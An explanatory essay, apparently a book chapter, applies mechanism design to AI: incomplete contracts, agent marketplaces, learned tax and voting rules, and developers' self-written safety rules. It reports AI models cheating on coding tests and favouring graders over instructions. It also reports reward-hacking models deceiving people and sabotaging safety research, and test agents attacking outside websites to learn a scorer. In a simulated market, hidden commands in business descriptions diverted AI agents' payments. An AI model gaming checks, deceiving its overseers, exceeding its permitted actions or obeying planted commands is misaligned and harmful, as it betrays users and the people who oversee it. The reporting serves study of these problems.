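*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared such failures with gaps in contracts between people. A seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. People leave gaps because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort and courts can't verify some of what matters. Developers likewise overlook side effects, save on engineering and have goals that nobody knows how to put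 into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that developers should expect gaps and design around them, as economists do when they look for the best incomplete contract.

Sometimes the best contract rewards a measurable task less than it could. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could make a self-driving car worse at cooperating with other drivers.

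People also fill gaps in their contracts. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. She walks around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it, because she could otherwise lose her job, have to pay for the damage or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would have no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI agents will need some way to consult the laws and customs that people rely on, because no developer could write all of these into a reward.

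The comparison between workers and AI agents is weaker when it comes to motives. A worker has her own goals before she signs the contract, whereas a reward function helps form an AI agent's goals. Both can gain from a loophole, but if an AI agent finds one during training, the training also makes similar behaviour more likely in future. Separability, the assumption that incentives leave motives unchanged, therefore cannot hold for an AI agent in training.

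### Evidence on reward hacking

**Reward hacking** means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. Rogero (2026) reviews recent evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a model cheated on a programming task in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the instructions added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when they asked for only methods the task's designer had probably intended. So even an express term in the contract may not make a model do what the developer intended.

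More recently, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more often. Two found that they generally do, though each found one company's models to be an exception. A third found the opposite.

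Other studies looked at how training affects motives. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that when human instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded, OpenAI's o3 model increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. Anthropic found that models that had learned to reward hack were also much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the models during training that the hacks were acceptable limited this effect. Why this works is poorly understood and the method has gaps, but the result resembles the Bonn experiment, in which the effect of a fine depended on what people inferred from it about the person who set it.

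In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hurwicz's distinction between a game and the true game applies here. A developer who designs a test may consider only the moves the instructions allow, but a capable AI agent can make any move its surroundings permit.

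### A simulated market for tacos

Companies are also building AI agents to buy and sell for people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated markets in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent could search for businesses, question their agents, receive offers and pay.

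Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as live music. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price, and any other purchase was worth nothing. For example, a customer who wanted live music and a dish that costs $11 on average would gain $12 by buying the dish for $10 at a restaurant with live music, but would lose $10 if the restaurant had none.

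When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. With a more realistic search, most of the companies' own models still did better than a shopper who knew every price but not which restaurants had the right features.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

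All the models also favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Even the model that compared offers most, GPT-4.1 in the market for contractors, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. A business in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or cutting its prices.

Some businesses in the experiment also cheated by inventing awards and customer reviews or by hiding commands to the customer's AI agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation, but with several weaker models the hidden commands often diverted every payment to the cheating business. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, so the exact figures are out of date. Susceptibility to manipulation varied greatly between models, so it may be easier to fix than the preference for first offers,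 which every model shared.

### Real goods and unequal AI agents

The taco market used invented customers, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their actual belongings. Each employee had $100 to spend and told a chatbot what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee got a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

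Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time but carried out the trades from only one. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting a less capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same item sold for an average of $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. These were large differences, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. In one version, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and in another, Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

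People did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Telling an AI agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its prices.

Anthropic presents this result as a warning about inequality, but it sells both models, and the result gives customers a reason to buy the better one. Suppose a better model costs $1 more per trade and improves the price for its owner by $2.50. Ada and Ben would each pay for it. Once both have it, the advantages cancel out and each is $1 worse off, unless the better models also find trades that the others would have missed. Opus users completed about two more deals each on average, so some of the benefit may have come from such trades.

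Voluntary participation protects people less when they delegate the decision to an AI agent that stays in a market when leaving would serve them better. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which sellers know more than buyers, and compares the results with an earlier experiment on people. More AI agents took part than people had, but their trade was concentrated on fewer sellers. Some buyers' AI agents kept returning to the market even though they earned less than they would have by staying out.

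### Whose interests the AI agent serves

If Ben sends an AI agent to buy a painting, he wants a good painting at a low price. The agent's developer may earn a commission from galleries, and the marketplace's owner may take a percentage of each sale and so benefit from a higher price. Bansal and colleagues left out the developer's and owner's interests. They told each customer's agent to get that customer the best result, and they attribute the losses to mistakes rather than conflicting interests. A commercial marketplace could have both mistakes and conflicting interests.

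An owner could also profit from the AI agents' mistakes. If a real marketplace passed all messages through a central system, as the simulation did, its owner could charge businesses for faster delivery or secretly delay a rival's offer by a second. The customer's AI agent would see only a slow reply, which has many innocent explanations, so the delay would be a safe deviation.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that technical standards already cover how an AI agent connects to a service, pays and proves its identity. No standard yet determines which agent gets something that many want, so the marketplace operator can decide. Studies of AI shoppers, also reviewed in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), have found overspending and choices that depend heavily on the model used.

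Unrelated mistakes by different AI agents largely cancel out in a big market. But if millions of people use the same model, and it is consistently biased toward the first offer, prices will partly reflect who answers fastest. Hadfield and Koh add that some distortions could help consumers by changing demand so that a monopolist lowers its price.

Sellers' AI agents can also keep prices high without agreeing to. In experiments, pricing programs that learned independently have settled on prices above the competitive level, and there is evidence that the same happened at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Tom and Vera had to trust each other to block the road together, but these programs learn from past prices that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

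### An auction for the content of answers

OpenAI shows advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, but an operator could also sell influence over the answers themselves. In 2024 Ermis Soumalias, Michael Curry and Sven Seuken proposed an auction to sell such influence. A chatbot drafts several answers, and each advertiser reports how much it would gain from each one. The mechanism then picks an answer by lottery, with better odds for answers that advertisers value more or that the chatbot would have been likely to give anyway. The payments make the auction strategy-proof for advertisers.

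Without the lottery, such an auction works like VCG. Suppose a user asks how to spend a weekend in the hills, and a hotel and a boot maker want to influence the answer. The amounts below are in cents.

| Draft answer | Worth to the user | Worth to the hotel | Worth to the boot maker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Recommends the hotel | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Recommends the boots | 4 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

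The chatbot recommends the hotel. Without the hotel, it would have recommended the boots, an answer worth a total of 11 cents to everyone else. The hotel's answer is worth only 7 cents to them, so the hotel pays the difference of 4 cents. The boot maker could win only by claiming that its answer was worth more than 8 cents to it, and would then pay 8 cents for an answer worth 7.

"Truthful" describes only what advertisers tell the mechanism about their own gains, so a boot maker can bid honestly and still sell boots that leak. The user reports nothing, so the operator must supply the numbers in the second column. If it gives the user's interests half weight, the totals become 5, 8.5 and 9. The chatbot then recommends the boots, and the boot maker pays 6.5 cents. The operator earns more and the user gets a worse answer, yet honest bidding is still best for both advertisers. In the original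 proposal, the operator makes a similar choice when it decides how far advertisers may move an answer from what the chatbot would otherwise have said.

### Learning to set taxes

An operator could also train an AI system to choose the auction's rules. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the name for training neural networks to find mechanisms. Theorists still have no general solution for the most profitable auction with just two items and two bidders. The neural network RegretNet rediscovered known solutions to simpler cases. It also found auctions that earned more than earlier designs in cases where the best auction is unknown. Other networks have learned to return more of VCG's surplus to participants without giving them a reason to lie.

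The goal was clear in these cases, but less so in the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues first described in 2020. They built a simple video game in which artificial players gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. The more skilled players learned to specialise in building, while the others sold them materials. Each player was rewarded for income after tax and penalised for work. A second AI system set the tax rate for each income bracket, and the game divided the revenue equally among the players.

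The researchers trained the tax-setting system to maximise total pre-tax income multiplied by a measure of equality. It learned rates similar to those given by an existing economic theory of optimal taxation. All the rates were above 50%, and they reached 80% for people on lower incomes, which few governments would consider. The artificial players also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another. An early test with human players gave unclear results.

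The result depends on how the researchers chose to combine income and equality. Suppose one tax schedule produces a total income of 100 and an equality score of 0.5, and another produces 90 and 0.6. Multiplying the two figures gives 50 for the first and 54 for the second, so the system picks the second. If the researchers had squared income before multiplying, the products would have been 5,000 and 4,860, and the system would have picked the first. A government could describe either formula as a balance between productivity and equality.

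Seth Karten and colleagues updated this approach in 2025 with the LLM Economist. Language models simulate workers whose incomes and backgrounds are based on US census data, and another language model proposes the taxes. In one version, the simulated workers also vote.

### Learning to win votes

Democratic AI, a Google DeepMind project, used people's votes in place of the researchers' formula. Groups of four people played a game in which each player received coins every round and could put some of them into a shared pool. The pool grew, and a rule divided it among the players. In some groups, one player received ten coins a round and the other three received fewer. After playing under two different rules, people voted for the one they preferred. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained another system to find a rule that would win the networks'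 simulated votes.

To see the problem it faced, suppose the rich player has ten coins, and each of the others has four and puts two into the pool, which then grows by 60%. The table shows how many coins each player has at the end of the round.

| How the rule divides the pool | Rich player, after giving 10 | Each other player, in that case | Rich player, after giving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
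| By number of coins given | 16.0 | 5.2 | 10.0 |
| By share of own coins given | 10.2 | 7.1 | 10.0 |

The poorer players would like equal division if the rich player gave everything, but that rule makes giving nothing far more attractive, and in experiments contributions collapse under it. Dividing the pool in proportion to the coins each player gave keeps the rich player contributing but widens the gap between rich and poor. The system found a rule close to the one in the last row, and it returned very little to players who gave less than about half of what they had. This rule won more votes from new groups of players than the researchers' alternatives or the rules that other people devised in the role of planner.

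A successor called HCMD-zero begins with a random rule, collects votes on it, trains a better one on imitations of those voters and repeats the process with new people. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong human-designed alternatives. Researchers don't have to guess what a good rule looks like, but they still choose the game, recruit the voters and decide how to count the votes.

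In Democratic AI, voters from an online platform for paid tasks chose the winning rule by simple majority. The researchers also chose to make three players poor and one rich, and a different rule might have won with three rich players and one poor one. The experimenters supplied the coins, so nobody had earned them or taken them from anyone else. The winning rule takes into account how much each player starts with but, like a welfare weight, not how they got it.

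### Impartial or merely hard to check

A learned mechanism has no family, career or political party to protect, and lobbyists cannot persuade it to make exceptions once its developers have fixed the objective. Researchers can also test it on thousands of simulated groups, and on volunteers, before anyone has to live under it. In one study of repeated auctions that Tacchetti and colleagues describe, artificial bidders learned to collude more often in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. Telling the bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive. A government could use such simulations to discover a risk of collusion before it sells public land.

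Democratic AI's success against human planners supports this case, though only for a small game. Tacchetti and colleagues, most of whom work for Google DeepMind and several of whom helped build the system, say the research is still mostly proof of concept and not ready for use on real policies.

Scott Alexander defended formal rules on the grounds that anyone can inspect a formula. People usually cannot inspect a neural network this way. The Democratic AI team partly avoided the problem by giving their system no memory, so that they could describe its rule simply, but this also limited the rules it could find. If a neural network designed a more complicated tax system that favoured one industry, the design might look like the solution to a difficult problem.

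An interested designer could influence such a system without changing the final rule by choosing an objective that suits it, recruiting sympathetic voters, or simulating workers who respond to taxes in a convenient way. The network would then optimize that objective impartially, much as a strategy-proof auction treats every bidder alike even though the seller chose the reserve price.

Participants can interfere with the training too, as raters can when their choices train a chatbot. The poorer players could reject every rule that left the rich player with more than a few coins, even rules they would otherwise accept. These training methods don't guarantee honest votes, and a clever player may find ways to exploit the finished rule that the players imitated in training never tried.

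Votes are also an imperfect measure of what is good for people, as users' clicks were for ChatGPT. The players judged each rule after a short game, so a system trained on their votes could miss harm that took years to appear. An auditor could test the finished rule on new players over a longer period. The auditor would also need the objective, the voting records and the simulated population to find out whose interests had shaped the rule.

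## Rules for AI developers that the developers help to write

An auditor can get an AI developer's records only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. Developers write their own safety policies, negotiate terms with their auditors and lobby on the laws, so they help design these rules and are also agents under them.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, must each decide whether to pause work on a new AI model until they have made it safer. The table gives Alder's payoff first and Birch's second.

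| | Birch pauses | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alder continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch pauses, Alder gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If Birch continues, Alder gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. Continuing is therefore **dominant**, meaning it is Alder's best choice whatever Birch does. Birch is in the same position, so both continue and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

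A penalty of more than 1 for continuing (or more than 4, if an inspector catches only one violation in four) makes pausing the dominant strategy for both companies. They should welcome the penalty, because it raises their payoffs from 2 to 3. A developer that asks for regulation may therefore be sincere without being altruistic. But someone still has to set and collect the penalty.

If the companies face the same choice repeatedly, they may not need an outside enforcer. Alder can promise to pause for as long as Birch does, and never again after Birch continues. By continuing, Birch would gain 1 in that round and lose 1 in every later round, so it will keep pausing if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. The arrangement fails if Birch can continue in secret, or if a lead gained in a single round decides who wins the market.

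The table shows payoffs for only the two companies. Two petrol stations choosing between a high price and a low one could have the same payoffs, and a penalty for cutting prices would help the stations at drivers' expense. Whether enforcing a pause raises collective welfare depends on how the new models would affect other people.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that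 paused could no longer do useful safety research. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's argument is about the risk to society, while the payoffs in the game are to the companies themselves. Both give a developer a reason to continue when its rivals do, so a company that cared only about profit could have made the same change and defended it in the same words.

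Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it can match their precautions.

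Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each promise to pause if the other does. Both keep their promises whether they both pause or both continue. If the promises also depended on a third company pausing, and it never did, neither Alder nor Birch would have to pause. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies.

Most of the checking under this policy depends on Anthropic. Its chief executive and a designated member of staff decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, though the board and a separate trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the risks that competitors would create anyway. About once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. Employees may be better able to detect a breach. Anthropic gives regular staff the unredacted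 risk reports, accepts anonymous complaints and says it will protect complainants from retaliation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no fine for a breach, and the board can change it after consulting the trust. The change log in its July edition lists four more revisions since February. Anthropic published the February change, so it did not cheat the way a seller who invents a bid does. But a promise that the company can rewrite before keeping it becomes a burden is not a commitment in the sense mechanism designers need. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider every developer's safety promises worthless.

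### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the private negotiations.

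Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Both worry that evaluators could pass secrets to competitors. The fear is reasonable, but the same facts may matter for safety. For instance, the amount of computing power used to train a model would interest both competitors and anyone trying to predict what the next model could do.

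Control over a report's wording can also matter when its findings don't change. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters' reporting, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same.

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October came closer to its public pledge. Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR can object publicly without revealing what was removed.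 This right is valuable because readers could not otherwise tell whether a removal was necessary or just convenient for Anthropic.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, still needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand an evaluator's rights as it gets to know the evaluator, so a new evaluator has a reason to be agreeable at first.

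Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that own shares in the company. But even an unpaid evaluator may need a developer's permission to do its work. Fear of losing that access could then discourage criticism, much as fear of losing the next contract did for the auditors in Gujarat.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain publicly but could not order the company to stop training a model.

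### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated a draft, according to reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive and government officials helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the lunch where the others agreed to it, but did not sign.

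The accord is one page long. Each company promises to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to test the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process. The companies will also meet to set standards. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

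*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other". In the repeated game, Alder could police Birch because it could see what Birch did and respond. Under the accord, auditors and internal teams report to the board of the company they are checking, so a rival might never learn of a breach.

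The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties. A company that broke it might lose customers' trust, and one that falsely claimed to have passed an audit could face a lawsuit for deceiving them. But a company that quietly did less than it promised would face few consequences unless someone published the details.

The original text also had no deadlines, but the White House and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has an auditor, but they don't help anyone judge the auditor's quality.

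### Laws with penalties

California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require an independent audit.

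Each company writes its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. The $1 million fine is also small. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about 18 hours, and a larger one in less. If breaking a single promise brought in a week's revenue, the developer would gain far more than it lost to the fine.

Other American proposals focus on who checks the developers. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic also backed, provides for annual independent audits. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

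OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and letting the public report them for misconduct. SB 813, as first introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers' models, and that certification help developers defend themselves in court if a model injured someone. If a certificate would save a developer $40 million in expected damages, the developer would be willing to pay a certifier several million dollars, and would prefer the one least likely to refuse. The attorney general would have to withdraw approval from lax certifiers quickly enough to make leniency unprofitable.

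The European Union has stronger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, appoint its own experts to evaluate a model and restrict or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing access to the European market could cost a large company far more.

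Developers had a part in these rules too. Independent experts consulted about a thousand participants, including the developers, before drafting a code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, 14 months before its chief executive drafted the American accord. Its refusal is consistent with a preference for voluntary rules, although Meta argued at the time that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

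### Expertise and self-interest

Developers know things that regulators need to know. They were the first to find out how models behave when they detect a test, and which safeguards users can get around. A regulator who ignored this knowledge might require tests that any model could pass. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies that helped write a rule may also be more willing to follow it, since they have had a chance to remove requirements they consider pointless.

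Developers can use the same knowledge to shape rules in their own favour. Suppose a rule requires an audit that costs $5 million a year whatever a company's size. That is trivial for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but it is a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. If the start-up closes and the large developer makes an extra $10 million a year in profit from its former customers, it gains more than it spends on the audit, even if the audit finds nothing.

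The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act count against this version of the complaint, but according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the thresholds protect them from higher costs. They may have a stronger complaint about access, because it is hard to object to a clause they have not read. In August 2026 the White House met the largest developers to discuss how the government should regulate advanced models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy.

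Large developers can also benefit from rules too weak to change anything. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord "seeks to sidestep new government rules". Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify" its steps later, but they do not ask for a law. Amodei has gone further and wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that can block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Those rules would constrain Anthropic as well as its rivals, though the proposal places little burden on the company until a legislature acts on it.

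As with the spectrum auctions, a company's support for a rule shows only that it expects to do better with the rule than without it. The amendments it requests would be better evidence of its motives. If developers mainly contribute expertise, they would probably propose changes that make dangers easier to detect, and specialists with no ties to them would usually agree. If they mainly protect themselves, they would probably ask mostly for lower penalties, control over publication and the right to choose their auditors. Legislators could make this comparison possible by publishing every draft and the changes each company requested.

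A regulator could also run a version of the Gujarat experiment, but pay every evaluator from a common fund so that the only difference was how evaluators were chosen. If evaluators chosen by developers missed more problems than randomly assigned ones, it would be hard to defend letting developers choose. Because there are only a few large developers, the regulator would need many tests to get a clear answer, but it could test each model for several risks.

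The strongest evidence would be a developer following a rule that cost it a lot of money. If Anthropic gained a clear lead and then delayed a profitable model, as it has promised to do, its conditional commitment would deserve more trust. So far, the developers' influence is easiest to see in who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. The talks over publication rights fit the less flattering explanation, but Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that evaluators can win better terms.

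### People who were not in the room

Voluntary rules satisfy the participation constraint for developers, since any company that expects to lose by signing can refuse, but the people affected by the developers' models don't have that choice. OpenAI's agents targeted an Australian government website, according to Eastland, but Australia has no role in the American accord. Hugging Face was also a target, though it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

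The public can try to influence the rules through elections. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. Trump has also set up a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will first consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), but it does not have to do what they ask.

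In the EU, a company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer, and anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national authority. Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines. People harmed by a model may still be able to claim damages under ordinary law, but by then the model is already in use.

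New Zealand needed the consent of Māori to finish its fishing quota system. But an AI developer can finish a model, and agree with the government on how to check it, without the consent of anyone the model might harm.
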